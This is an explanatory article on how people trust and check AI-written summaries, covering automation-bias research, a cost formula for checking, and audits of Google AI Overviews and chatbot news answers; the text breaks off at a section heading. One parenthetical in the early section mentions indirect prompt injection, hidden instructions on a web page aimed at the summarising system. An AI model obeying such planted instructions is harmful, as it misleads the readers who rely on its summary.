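# Trust in AI-written summaries and the risks of relying on AI to read for us

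## What it means to let an AI system read for you

An AI summary is a shorter text that an AI system writes from one or more sources, for someone to read instead of the sources. Most of these systems are large language models, programs that learn to produce prose from enormous amounts of text. AI summaries appear above web search results, in chatbot replies to an uploaded PDF, in email programs, and in notes for people who missed a meeting. Delegated reading is the wider practice of letting an AI system choose or read the sources, and then working from its account of them.

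Reading AI summaries is already common. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center report based on a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults, found that six in ten read the AI summaries at the top of search results, three in ten do not, and one in ten are not sure. Among adults under 30, 72% read them, according to Pew's *A majority of Americans overall say they read AI search summaries*. How often a summary appears depends a good deal on how the person asks. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery sent 55,393 trending queries to Google in March and April 2026 and got a summary for 13.7% of all the queries, but for 64.7% of those phrased as questions. Trending queries are not a fair sample of everything people search for, so the true overall figure could be higher or lower, but the gap between questions and other queries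 is large enough to take seriously.

### One question, five steps

A tenant with a forty-page lease wants to move out early. She uploads the lease to a chatbot and asks what it says about ending the contract early. A few seconds later, she gets four sentences and a page number. There are five steps between her question and that answer, and at each one she loses sight of something.

The system first needs sources. The tenant has made most of that choice herself, by uploading one file. But suppose the landlord sent an amendment last year as a separate attachment. The system does not have it, and the answer may give no hint of the gap. If she types her question into a search engine instead, the choosing moves out of sight altogether. Xu and colleagues compared the websites that Google's summaries cite with the first page of ordinary results for the same query, and 29.8% of the cited domains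 did not appear on that page. The cited sites were on average more credible than the ordinary results, so this is no complaint about quality. Still, the reader sees only the sources that got in, never the candidates. (A page that gets in may also carry hidden instructions aimed at the system, an attack that goes by the name of indirect prompt injection.)

The next step is extraction, which turns the file into something a model can process. A scanned lease is a picture of words, and even a clean PDF may store a table as marks at positions on a page, so software has to work out which number belongs to which row. In *ParseBench-2*, Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues (2026) test this step for errors that would matter to someone using the result, such as a flipped negation, an amount of $4,200 that comes out as $4,700, or a lost strikethrough that makes deleted words seem to be still in force. They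 point out that older accuracy scores average over a whole page, so one wrong digit on a long page barely changes them. *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), a benchmark of AI systems answering questions from office documents, found misread numbers, shifted table rows and lost footnotes when the systems worked from the original PDFs. The tenant still has her original lease, but she will probably never see the converted copy that the system worked from.

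The system then selects which passages to use. The break clause may be on page 11, the rules on notice on page 26 and the fees in a schedule at the back, and a correct answer needs all of them. *GDP.pdf* (Garre, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) collected 100 questions that professionals had about real documents and examined how leading models went wrong. It says of contracts and leases: "The cited clause is usually real. It is just not the governing one." In an insurance question about a collision with a motorhome that someone lived in full-time, the models read the main coverage clause correctly but stopped there, although exclusions further on removed the cover. With old property deeds, models quoted sections that an amendment had already replaced. Someone reading the answer sees the passage the system used but not the ones it passed over.

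Conditions such as "unless" and "provided that" tend to be at risk when an AI system condenses a document, because a short answer has little room for them. The system can also substitute general knowledge for what the document says. When Garre and colleagues asked how to drill a particular titanium alloy pipe, every model recommended a type of drill bit that is reasonable as general advice but that the attached document advises against. Similarly, a tenant who asks about her lease could get the usual notice period for leases like hers instead of the one she agreed to.

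She might test the answer by asking whether the lease mentions a fee. A correct reply would prove that the system can find the fee, but not that the fee played any part in its first answer. *Reading Is Not Using* (2026), a study of AI systems that analyse company filings for investors, uses the term "retrieval–integration gap" for the difference between what a system can retrieve from a document and what affects its judgment.

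A citation, whether a page number or a link, tells the reader where to look but doesn't show whether the source supports the claim. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) followed the links in research reports by 14 models. The leading models' links nearly always worked and mostly led to a page on the right topic, but the page supported the specific claim only 39% to 77% of the time, depending on the model.

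### How much the reader hands over

The tenant's upload is the mildest case of delegated reading. She chose the document, wrote the question, and has the original on her desk, so she can in principle find any mistake the AI made by reading the forty pages herself.

When a search engine puts an AI summary above its results, it chooses the summary's sources for readers. They may not have asked for a summary, since the search engine decides which queries get one. But the ordinary results are still on the same page, so readers may notice if several of them contradict the summary.

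She hands over much more with an agent, an AI system that takes several steps by itself, such as searching, opening pages and writing a report. She asks about tenants' rights to leave early and gets twelve pages with sixty links. *Reading Is Not Using* says the user of such a system "receives back a judgment rather than a document". By then, the text has usually gone through several stages of processing, which Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) compare to a telephone game in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* In the open-source research systems they analyzed, one component condenses web pages, another writes notes from the condensed versions, and a third assembles the report. The third component may therefore be working from notes on a summary of the page it cites.

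Hirsch and colleagues checked sampled sentences from each component against that component's own input, counting both invented content and faulty citations as mistakes. Components that handled one document at a time made mistakes in roughly 1% to 15% of sentences. In one system, the component that summarised all the documents from a search together made mistakes in 62%. The components ran on different models, some much weaker than others, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, it fits the guess that relying on AI to read one lease is safer than relying on it to answer a whole question about housing law.

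A standing digest goes further, because the user sets up a daily summary of her mail, or of meetings she skips, and then asks nothing. Each morning the system decides what to include. If she had asked a question, a thin answer might have made her suspicious, but when the digest omits her landlord's letter about new terms, she gets no such warning. The letter is at least still in her inbox, whereas if nobody recorded a meeting, she has no original to check.

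People seem to want a limit on how much they delegate to AI. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 US adults with some experience of AI about 45 tasks that an agent might do for them, from booking travel to managing money. They argue that delegation involves several things that can vary separately: who carries out the task, how far the person works alongside the system, who leads, and who has the final say. Many respondents were content to let the AI do much of the work as long as they kept oversight or the final say. The scenarios were imagined, so people may act differently with a real inbox. A digest can also limit the user's final say, because although the tenant can still answer or ignore any message, in practice she decides only about those the digest mentions.

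### Trust and reliance

Suppose the chatbot told the tenant that she can leave with two months' notice and no fee.

*Trust* is her belief that the system will serve her well when she cannot be sure of it. *Reliance* is what she does, which here is writing to the landlord because of the answer, whether or not she reads the lease first. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies of people taking advice from AI, makes the same distinction between an attitude and observable behaviour. If the lease does contain a fee and she accepts the answer, that is *over-reliance*. If there is no fee, but she rejects the answer and stays on, paying another six months' rent, that is *under-reliance*.

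Her trust is *calibrated* when it matches how reliable the system is on the task at hand. She might reasonably trust it a lot to find the clause headed "Termination" and much less to work out whether a later amendment changed that clause. *Automation bias* means relying on a machine's output instead of looking at the evidence oneself. She shows it if she accepts the chatbot's answer even though the lease is open in front of her at the schedule of fees. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by experts from many countries, describes two forms of this bias from older research on aviation and monitoring tasks. People act on wrong advice from an automated system, and they also overlook problems that the system fails to flag.

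People often rely on what they trust, but trust and reliance can also occur separately. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists reasons other than trust for relying on a system, including saving time and reducing workload. A tenant whose notice is due at midnight may use an answer she barely believes. A survey that finds low trust in AI therefore doesn't show that people use it carefully.

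A good track record can mislead too. Someone who accepts everything from a system that is right 95% of the time will do well on average, but she has shown no ability to spot the other 5%. Raees and Papangelis would call this mere compliance. Appropriate reliance, in the definition they adopt, requires telling correct advice from incorrect and acting on the difference. That definition suits experiments in which a system makes one recommendation and a person accepts or rejects it. It is harder to apply to summaries, because four sentences about a lease may contain eight claims, and the tenant may be right to rely on only seven of them.

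### Why an omission is harder to notice

A false statement in a summary is at least visible. The tenant might remember something from signing that contradicts "no fee", or think it sounds too good to be true, and she can then search the lease for the phrase. An omission gives her nothing to search for, so to find out whether the summary left out something important, she has to do the job she gave the AI and read through the lease for anything that might matter.

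Checking citations does not fix this. She could check every sentence of a summary against the page it cites and find them all accurate, but still miss the one condition that changes the outcome because it is on a page the summary never mentions. The missing piece can be as small as a footnote. In an example from Garre and colleagues, models had to list the first five companies to offer paid bereavement leave, using a table that ran over several pages. A footnote changed the date for Mastercard and took it out of the top five. Most models ignored the footnote and returned a fluent list with the wrong company in it.

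When an AI says that a document doesn't contain something, the reader has an especially hard time checking the answer, because it gives no page to turn to. *ContractEval* (2025) counted how often models answered "no related clause" when the contract did contain one. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 1.1% of such cases and the GPT-4.1 models in about 7%, while several smaller open models did it far more often. These models are old now, but the same answer from a newer model is just as hard to check.

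### What readers gain

For most documents, the realistic alternative to an AI summary is not reading them at all. Few tenants study all forty pages of a lease, and nobody reads every article on a subject. A mostly accurate summary can leave these people better informed than they would have been without it.

The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) asked people in dozens of countries who get news from chatbots why they do so. Speed was a reason for 39%, while 36% wanted complicated stories summarised, 35% wanted stories from different outlets in one place, and 33% wanted news translated into their own language. These are self-reported reasons, and nobody measured whether people saved time or understood the news better. The translation figure still deserves some weight, because a person who cannot read the original loses little by not opening it. Bengio and colleagues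 also count easier access to complex topics in medicine, public health and science among AI's positive effects on what people can find out.

Summaries can also lead people to sources. *Creative Reading* (2026) describes "reading to discard", where someone short of time uses summaries to decide which texts deserve a closer look. It contrasts this with a student who writes an essay on a classic novel from summaries, and a researcher who cites a paper after only querying it through an agent. All three may use the same tool, but whether they should rely on it depends on whether the reading itself is the point and how much the details matter.

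### Kinds of evidence

Several kinds of research bear on that question, each useful for different things. Theories of attention and effort predict when people will stop checking, including when checking takes more effort than it seems to be worth. Audits compare summaries with their sources and count the errors. They measure the system but not whether anyone believes it, and their results depend heavily on the material. Garre and colleagues kept a question only if at least two leading models had failed it, so the best model's pass rate of 30.7% in July 2026 reflects deliberately hard cases and would be a poor estimate of how it performs on ordinary work.

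In controlled experiments, researchers show people summaries, some of them deliberately wrong, and can establish that a wrong summary causes a wrong decision, but only for volunteers doing a task somebody else chose. Records of real use, such as click logs, capture what people do when they choose their own tasks, but not whether those who didn't click were right not to. Surveys add people's reasons, though people may misremember or want to look sensible. To see a habit form, researchers have to follow the same people for weeks or months. Bengio and colleagues identify the shortage of such studies as a major gap, along with researchers' limited access to data on real conversations.

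Security tests show that someone can manipulate a summary, and under what conditions, but not how often anyone tries. Case reports trace how a bad summary got past the people who should have caught it. They cover only the failures that came to light, so they can't show how often summaries fail. Trials of remedies measure whether a warning or an enforced pause makes people reject more wrong answers. The better trials also measure how many more right answers people reject as a result.

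## Theories of why people stop checking

Psychologists and engineers were studying why people stop checking machines decades before anyone had a chatbot. Much of the evidence in their field, human factors, which studies how people work with equipment, comes from cockpits, ships and factories. Lee and See (2004) describe some of the standard cases in *Trust in Automation*. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and failed to take over as it crashed the plane. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators made the opposite mistake and rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

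Several of the older findings are more worrying for reading than they were for ships, because someone who acts on a wrong summary may never discover the error. A ship's crew at least learns that the navigation was wrong when the ship runs aground.

### Misuse and disuse

Much of the field's vocabulary comes from a 1997 review by Parasuraman and Riley. They use *misuse* to mean over-reliance on automation, which can lead people to monitor it badly or make biased decisions, and *disuse* to mean neglecting automation that would help. Designers and managers commit *abuse* when they automate a job without considering how well people can perform the part that remains. An example would be an employer who replaces a team's reading with AI summaries and then expects each person to check two hundred a day.

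According to Parasuraman and Riley, false alarms commonly lead people to ignore or underuse automated systems, and designers often cause these alarms by overlooking how rare the problem is. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of summaries are wrong, and that a program flags 90% of the wrong ones but also 10% of the right ones. Out of 1,000 summaries, it flags 18 of the 20 that are wrong and 98 of the 980 that are right. About five in six flags are false alarms, even though the program sounds accurate. A reader who has checked a dozen flagged summaries and found nothing wrong may well start to ignore every flag.

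### How trust builds on itself

According to Lee and See, how much people rely on a system depends on both their trust in it and their confidence in their own ability. In one study they describe, a navigation aid's errors reduced drivers' trust and reliance more in a city they knew than in an unfamiliar one. Something similar probably happens with reading. A tenant who catches a chatbot misreading a lease may keep using it because she doesn't trust her own reading either, whereas a solicitor can go back to reading leases herself.

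Besides calibration, the match between trust and reliability, Lee and See want trust to have two other properties. The first is *resolution*, meaning that large differences in what a system can do should produce large differences in trust. Someone with poor resolution trusts a summary of a two-page letter and a report on sixty web pages almost equally. The second is *specificity*, meaning that trust should attach to a particular function and change with the circumstances. Operators in the early experiments were fairly good at this. When one automatic controller developed a fault, they lost trust in it but not in similar controllers that worked independently.

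AI systems may make it harder for people to match their trust to a particular system or task. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025, *AI & Society*), a review of 35 experimental studies, describes research in which people applied the trust they had learned with one AI system to others, which they rarely do with human colleagues. A chatbot also summarises a recipe and a pension contract in the same window and the same style, so readers get little hint that they have moved to a task where it is less reliable.

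The most useful part of Lee and See's account is a feedback loop. People learn how well automation works mostly by relying on it, so people who distrust a system rarely use it enough to come to trust it. People who trust a system highly monitor it less often, so they miss some of its occasional faults and their trust can keep growing. A small difference in initial trust can therefore lead one person to use the system for everything and another to do everything by hand.

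Past experiences also continue to affect trust. Lee and See discuss a set of experiments in which one equation accounted for 60% to 86% of the variation in how much operators relied on the automation. In that equation, a fault does most of its damage to trust at once, and the effect then fades exponentially. For example, if half the effect remains after a week, a quarter remains after two weeks.

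How fast the loop runs depends on what people can see when they aren't checking. Software that highlights possible targets on a screen leaves the raw image visible, so users can compare the two at a glance. A summary takes the place of the original text. The original may be only a click away, but until readers open it they see only fluent sentences, which look much the same whether or not they are true.

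### Where attention goes

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the classic experiment on steady automation. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft on a PC for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions, and they had to step in when the routine missed one. For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes.

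After about 20 minutes, people whose automation performed at a steady level caught roughly a third of the malfunctions it missed, while those whose automation varied in performance caught roughly four in five. The steady group included people with low-performing automation as well as high-performing automation, so the difference did not come simply from the automation being good. A plausible reading is that changing performance gave people a reason to keep looking.

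When monitoring was the participants' only task, they detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was. These volunteers were novices and the failures came unrealistically often, but Lee and See report that researchers found the same pattern when they repeated the experiment with highly experienced pilots and rare faults. In another study, ten minutes of manual control partway through substantially improved people's detection of later failures.

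*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) divides the mistakes people make when they rely on automated aids into errors of omission and errors of commission. In a simulated flight, some participants had only gauges, while others also had a computer aid that monitored the gauges and recommended actions. The aid was very reliable but not perfect, and participants without it did better on the monitoring task. Those with the aid made errors of omission by missing events it failed to report. They made errors of commission by following some of its recommendations even when these contradicted their training and the gauges, which were always right.

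An error of omission in this sense is something a person fails to do, and it often follows from something the summary left out. If a summary of a lease doesn't mention that notice has to go by recorded post, the tenant will probably send an email. Expertise may protect less against these errors than against errors of commission. In a study of 27 radiologists reading mammograms with AI, which Romeo and Conti describe, the less experienced ones made more errors of commission, but errors of omission were about as common at every level of experience. The study was small and used images, so it is only weak evidence about text.

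In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey brought together research on complacency, meaning poor monitoring of a system, and automation bias, meaning deference to its advice, which had mostly been studied separately. They argued that the two overlap and that both depend on where people direct their attention. When other tasks compete for attention, people most easily neglect the automated one because it seems to run by itself. Parasuraman and Manzey found the problem in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that practice and instructions do not reliably remove it.

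### When a check is worth its cost

Moray and Inagaki objected in 2000 to the word "complacency", writing that to use it "is to blame the operator for failure to detect signals" (quoted in *Complacency*, an article by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance). Someone with several jobs can't watch one gauge all the time. Even if she checks it as often as its failure rate justifies, she will sometimes miss a failure, and it would be odd to call that a lapse. Lee and See mention Moray's term for such behaviour, *eutactic* monitoring, which balances the attention that checking takes against the chance that something has gone wrong.

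For summaries, a short formula expresses this balance. A check pays when

e · d · L > k

where *e* is the chance that the summary contains an error, *d* is the chance that a check finds the error if there is one, *L* is the loss if the error gets through, and *k* is the cost of the check. The left side is what a check saves on average, because it helps only if there is an error and the reader finds it.

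Suppose that 2% of summaries contain an error, that a check finds half of these errors, and that each check takes ten minutes of a reader's time, worth £2.50 at £15 an hour. One check in a hundred then finds an error, so the reader spends £250 on checking for each error she catches. Checking is worthwhile only if an error would cost her more than £250. It is clearly worthwhile for the tenant with six months' rent at stake, but not for someone choosing a film from a summary of its reviews.

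Checking for omissions is harder to justify, because finding one may mean reading the whole document. If ten minutes of checking finds only one omission in ten, the threshold for checking rises from £250 to £1,250. So a reader could reasonably check the sentences that matter to her and accept the risk of omissions, because finding them would take much longer.

The formula shows that skipping a check can be reasonable, but it ignores losses that fall on somebody else. A junior analyst who passes on a wrong summary may lose little herself while the client loses £10,000, and if she counts only her own loss she will check too little. The formula also counts only the error at hand, although a check also helps the reader judge how far to trust the next summary. A new user should therefore check more often than the formula recommends. She also has to know *e*, which she usually learns from experience,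 and that experience can mislead her badly.

### What familiarity does to the sum

Imagine someone who reads 1,000 AI summaries when she is new to the system, and another 1,000 when she is used to it. All the figures here are invented. By the later period the system has improved, and she checks far less often. Her checks are also less effective, partly because the errors that remain are subtler and partly because she skims. If *N* is the number of summaries and *c* is the share she checks, the number of errors that get past her is

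N · e · (1 − c · d)

| | Early use | Later use |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries with an error (*e*) | 10% | 2% |
| Share she checks (*c*) | 60% | 5% |
| Chance that a check finds the error (*d*) | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Errors in 1,000 summaries | 100 | 20 |
| Errors she catches | 48 | 0.5 |
| Errors that get past her | 52 | 19.5 |
| Share of errors that get past her | 52% | 97.5% |
| Total loss if each later error costs five times as much | 52 units | 97.5 units |

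If the stakes stay the same, she is much better off in the later period, even though she has almost stopped checking. But if she moves from news stories to contracts as her trust grows, five times as much is at stake on each summary, and her total loss nearly doubles although the system makes a fifth as many mistakes.

She might have good reason to check less. With the early figures, a £2.50 check pays once an error would cost about £31, and with the later ones it pays only above £250. That threshold has risen eightfold, while the cost of an error has risen fivefold. She is right to stop checking if an error cost her £40 at first and £200 later, but not if it cost £60 at first and £300 later.

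She cannot easily tell which of these cases applies to her. Early on she notices an error in 4.8% of the summaries she reads, and later in 0.05%, a 96-fold fall. The true error rate has fallen only fivefold. The rest of the fall is due to her checking a twelfth as often and being less likely to catch an error when she does check. If she put 0.05% into the formula as the true error rate, she would conclude that a check is worthwhile only when more than £10,000 is at stake. That threshold is wrong by a factor of forty, even though she applied the formula correctly.

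It would be better for her to count the errors she finds per check instead of per summary. In the later period she can expect to find half an error in 50 checks, a rate of 1%, which is the *e · d* in the formula. But 50 checks are too few to measure a rate of 1%, and about 60% of people in her position would find no errors at all. We would need records of experienced users to know whether real users let their checking drop this far.

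### Why a clean record proves little

Suppose a careful new user checks her first 30 summaries in full and finds no mistakes. Thirty checks are too few to establish that the system is very accurate, though it would be natural for her to conclude that it is. A system that errs in one summary out of twenty has a better than one-in-five chance of producing 30 correct summaries in a row, and one that errs in one out of ten has about a 4% chance. By the usual 95% standard, her checks rule out only error rates above about 9.5%.

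That calculation assumes that her checks never miss an error. If they find only half the errors, the same record is compatible with an error rate of almost 19%. To exclude a rate above 2%, she would need about 150 checks that miss nothing and find no errors, which would take 25 hours at ten minutes each. She also learns only about the kind of summary she checked, so thirty accurate summaries of news articles are weak evidence about a summary of a lease with an amendment.

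Early good results may also have a lasting effect on trust. Lee and See report that trust holds up better when automation starts out reliable and later declines than when it starts out unreliable and later improves. Romeo and Conti describe a study in which people who saw an AI system's strengths first relied on it more and made more mistakes, while those who saw its weaknesses first made fewer mistakes but underestimated it. Someone who tries out a chatbot on an easy document unintentionally puts herself in the same position as the people who saw the strengths first.

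### Excess trust, limited attention or sensible economy

Automation bias has at least three proposed explanations. People may believe the system is better than it is, they may have too little attention to spare for checking it, or they may have concluded, perhaps unconsciously, that checking isn't worth the trouble.

Excess trust has the most support in Romeo and Conti's review, which covers 19,774 participants and identifies trust and task complexity as the main factors. But trust leaves much unexplained. In a study of dermatologists, it accounted for at most 24.1% of the variation in reliance. In another study, radiologists rated the AI's advice as lower in quality but still relied on it. A general tendency to trust predicts even less. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a complacency questionnaire caught 53.4% of automation failures when the automation's reliability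 was constant, compared with 18.7% for low scorers. The questionnaire apparently didn't measure willingness to stop checking.

The flight simulations support the attention account, since people did the same kind of monitoring well when they had no other task. But Romeo and Conti also cite an earlier review that found automation bias in single tasks, especially when it was hard to verify that the automation was working correctly. The attention account can still explain this if a difficult check counts as a load on attention. For example, piecing together a break clause, a notice rule and a schedule of fees is demanding even without a second task.

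*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* describes the economic view as "resource-rational": people have limited time and mental capacity, so they may accept an answer unverified when a proper check would take more of either than they can spare. A maze-solving experiment with 731 people, discussed by Romeo and Conti, offers some support. It found that explanations could reduce over-reliance, which the experimenters attributed to how the effort of using an explanation on a hard task compares with the benefit. The economic view has an advantage over a general theory of laziness because it predicts when people will make the effort to check.

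*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* also tested these theories, by comparing how people in a flight simulation divided their attention with a calculated best strategy. People with steady, highly reliable automation monitored inefficiently, so they were not economising on attention perfectly. But they became more efficient over time, whereas complacency should have made them worse. A single theory cannot easily explain both findings.

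If people skip checks to save effort, they should check more when more is at stake. Romeo and Conti conclude that risk is not a significant factor, partly because people also over-rely on algorithms for low-stakes choices such as personal preferences. That argument is weak, since someone saving effort would skip the check when the stakes are low. A failure to check more at high stakes would count against the theory, but the evidence for that is thin. The experiment on risk that they cite had 40 participants, and those in the high-risk group trusted the system more but still monitored it effectively. Romeo and Conti also point to a hiring experiment in which stressing people's responsibility did not make them check more, but telling people they are responsible may not give them more to lose.

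Some researchers doubt that automation bias is a separate phenomenon. Three of the 35 studies found that people, including police officers and mental health practitioners, mainly accepted advice that agreed with what they already thought. Romeo and Conti reply that this tendency doesn't explain why people follow wrong advice they have said they dislike. Both explanations could apply to summaries. A tenant who hopes to leave without a fee is more likely to check an answer if it includes one, so her hopes affect which errors she misses, even if trust or tiredness explains why she checks so little overall.

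None of the 35 studies had people read a summary of a text. Participants judged things like scans, job candidates and loan applications, usually with one recommendation to accept or reject. Romeo and Conti also excluded conference papers, where much of the research on how people use computers appears. Their review is a good guide to what might make readers stop checking, but it doesn't show how much each cause matters for reading.

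*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes two forms of the bias, which would help separate the accounts. In *weak* automation bias, people follow the system without consulting contrary evidence they could easily check. In *strong* automation bias, they know about the contrary evidence but follow the system anyway. The effort of looking might explain the weak form, as might a lack of attention, but effort can't explain the strong form, because the person has already looked. The newer term "cognitive surrender", for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny, seems closer to the weak form.

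Researchers could use this in an experiment on summaries. They would give people summaries with the sources attached, tell them the true error rate, and separately vary how serious an error is for them, how long a check takes and whether they have a second task. They would record who opens the source and what each person sees there. If people open it more often when errors are more serious or checks are quicker, roughly as the formula requires, they are economising. If they keep skipping quick checks when a lot is at stake, they aren't economising, or at least not sensibly.

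A second task would distract readers and also make checking take more effort, so if fewer of them opened the source, either limited attention or a wish to save effort could explain it. The theories can be separated by looking at readers who still open the source at the right page. If the second task makes them overlook the clause that contradicts the summary, attention is the problem. If they can repeat the clause afterwards but still go with the summary, they trust the system too much.

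The familiarity example suggests another possibility: people may sensibly weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, but assume an error rate that is far too low. An experiment could test this by telling only half the participants the true rate. If the explanation is right, that half should check more, even with the same time and stakes as before.

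## Audits of how often AI summaries are wrong

The formula for when a summary is worth checking depends on *e*, the chance that the summary contains an error. Most readers can only guess at *e*, but auditors try to measure it. Recent audits have found errors in anywhere from about one claim in ten to nearly half of all answers, and much of that spread comes from differences in what the auditors counted as an error.

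The largest recent audit, by Xu and colleagues, examined AI Overviews, the summaries that Google puts above its search results. They sent 55,393 queries from the US in March and April 2026 and got 7,583 summaries, of which 7,491 had claims and sources they could check. They split these into 98,020 claims and found that the cited pages did not support 11.0% of them.

### Splitting a summary into claims

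A summary can be right about a date and wrong about a place, so auditors break it into small statements that could each be true or false and judge them one at a time. Xu and colleagues used an AI model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, for both steps.

One of their examples is a summary about the 2026 NFL Draft, the event at which American football teams choose new players. The model split the summary's opening sentence into one claim about the dates and city and another about the two venues. It rewrote fragments, such as the time of Round 1, as full sentences that make sense alone, and ended up with 13 claims. But it left out ESPN, one of the four television channels the summary named. Two people checked the 1,379 claims the model extracted from 100 summaries and found very few bad ones. However, the model had missed 273 others, about one in six, and an audit that relies on the extracted claims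 can't catch errors in those.

The model then compared each claim with the text of the pages that the summary cited, and chose one of five labels.

| Label | Share of claims | Example of a claim | What the cited pages contained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won an Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* | The same fact |
| Vague | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars will end at about 10:30 p.m. | That time for the 2025 ceremony, and a typical running time |
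| Ambiguous | 1.4% | The film *Good Grief* came out in 2024 | 2024 on one page, 2023 on another |
| Incorrect | 2.7% | Artemis II orbits the Moon | A flight around the Moon without entering orbit |
| Omitted | 7.0% | Coachella tickets are on sale at AXS | Other ticket sellers, but no mention of AXS |

The last three labels make up the 11.0%. "Omitted", the most common failure, confusingly means that the cited pages don't mention the claim. This method can't detect omissions in the usual sense because it checks only what the summary contains.

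Human reviewers agreed with 98 of 100 of the model's labels, so the labelling seems sound. The error rate depends more on what counts as an error. It is 2.7% if only claims that a cited page contradicts count, and 15.4% if "vague" claims count too, as the Oscars example suggests some of them should. Xu and colleagues also didn't read pages on social media and video sites, although many summaries cited them. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the summaries that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. The temperatures on cited forecast pages had often changed by the time the researchers' software saved them, so a summary that was accurate when Google wrote it could fail the check. About half of the queries concerned sport, so the overall rate is a poor guide to questions on other subjects, such as a lease.

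A reader who relies on a whole summary faces a higher risk than the failure rate per claim suggests. About 58% of the summaries contained at least one unsupported claim. With 13 claims per summary and an 11% failure rate, about 78% would contain one if the failures were spread at random. The share is lower because the failures cluster, and in 205 summaries fewer than half of the claims had support.

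### Journalists' verdicts on news

An answer about the news can consist of accurate claims and still mislead, for instance by leaving out one side of a dispute. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 271 journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries judged whole answers rather than individual claims. The European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, ran the study with the BBC. The journalists rated 2,709 answers that the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave in May and June 2025. The 30 questions came from real audience searches and were not chosen for their difficulty.

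The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers, or 81% if smaller issues are included. For accuracy, "significant" meant that an error could materially mislead the reader, which leaves a good deal to the journalist's judgement. Problems with sources were the most common significant issue, at 31%. They included giving no source at all, so an answer could have a significant issue without containing anything false. The closest measure of how often answers were wrong is the 20% with significant inaccuracies. Some of these errors were basic, such as when three assistants named Francis as the current Pope weeks after his death. Copilot did so in an answer that also gave the date he died.

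Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, compared with 30% to 37% for the other three assistants, and without it the overall rate would be about 34%. Problems with sources accounted for almost all of this difference, but all four assistants had similar rates of significant accuracy issues, between 18% and 22%. The prompts also asked the assistants to use a particular broadcaster's reporting where possible. Few ordinary users would ask for this, and it may have encouraged the assistants to credit that broadcaster wrongly.

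The broadcasters have an interest in the result because AI answers compete with their news, though they hid from the journalists which assistant had written each answer. The models tested, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are now old. When the EBU (2025) published the study, it said it was looking for ways to repeat the research regularly. However, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), published in July, still gives the 2025 figures.

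The BBC had run an earlier round in December 2024, and in the BBC's own set of answers, the share with significant issues fell from 51% to 37%. Some of this improvement is probably real, since the earlier round used paid versions of several assistants and the later one used free versions. But the later round also had fewer questions about fast-moving stories, which are hard for assistants. The share with significant inaccuracies fell only from 31% to 25%, which could be due to chance, given that one round had 362 answers and the other had 237.

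### Unsupported and false

A claim can match its source and still be false if the source is out of date. When the BBC asked about bird flu, Copilot answered that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford and cited a BBC article from 2006. The article was almost twenty years old, but a reader who only checked whether it supported the claim could miss the error.

Correct answers without proper support seem to be common. At the request of the New York Times, Oumi, a company that sells tools for building AI models, ran more than 4,000 short factual questions through Google. In early 2026, about 91% of the AI summaries contained the right answer, but only 39% were both right and fully supported by their sources. Oumi checked claims only against the passages that Google's links pointed to, not the rest of the page, which probably makes the summaries look worse than they are. The 91% may overstate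 their accuracy, because it covers only the answer to the question and not the other facts around it. Google objected that the questions were unlike real searches and that some of the reference answers were wrong.

The audits disagree most about health. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, sent Google 3,611 health questions in September 2026 and got summaries for 96.4% of them. Their checking program found support for 47.1% of the cited statements it could check. The program was stricter than human reviewers, and correcting for this raised the estimate to 56.7%, with a margin of error from 45% to 69%. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The summary included advice to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended.

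Yet Xu and colleagues had found health to be the best-supported topic, with 94.8% of claims passing. Both teams audited the same Google product, about five months apart. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that the results differ because their questions were harder. Their questions were harder, but this can't explain most of the gap, because support in their data fell only from 52% on the simplest questions to 46% on the most complex. The program's strictness doesn't explain the whole gap either, because human reviewers found support for only 67% of a sample of 100 statements.

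The difference may partly reflect how finely each team divided the text. Agnoli and colleagues used longer statements, about seven per summary, compared with roughly thirteen claims per summary for Xu and colleagues. A statement containing three claims fails if any one of them fails, so if each claim independently had an 11% chance of failing, the statement would fail about 30% of the time. The health figure from Xu and colleagues also rests on only 74 summaries, all for trending queries. These factors don't fully explain the difference, and settling it would require applying both methods to the same summaries.

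Agnoli and colleagues also scored the health summaries for medical quality and found that a summary's score had practically no relation to how well its citations supported it. Summaries with no citations scored about as well as the rest. One possible reason is that Google's model writes largely from what it learned in training and then adds links that fit, though the study can't show whether it does. If so, readers who find that a link doesn't support the advice may not learn much about whether the advice is sound.

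### What summaries leave out, and how people compare

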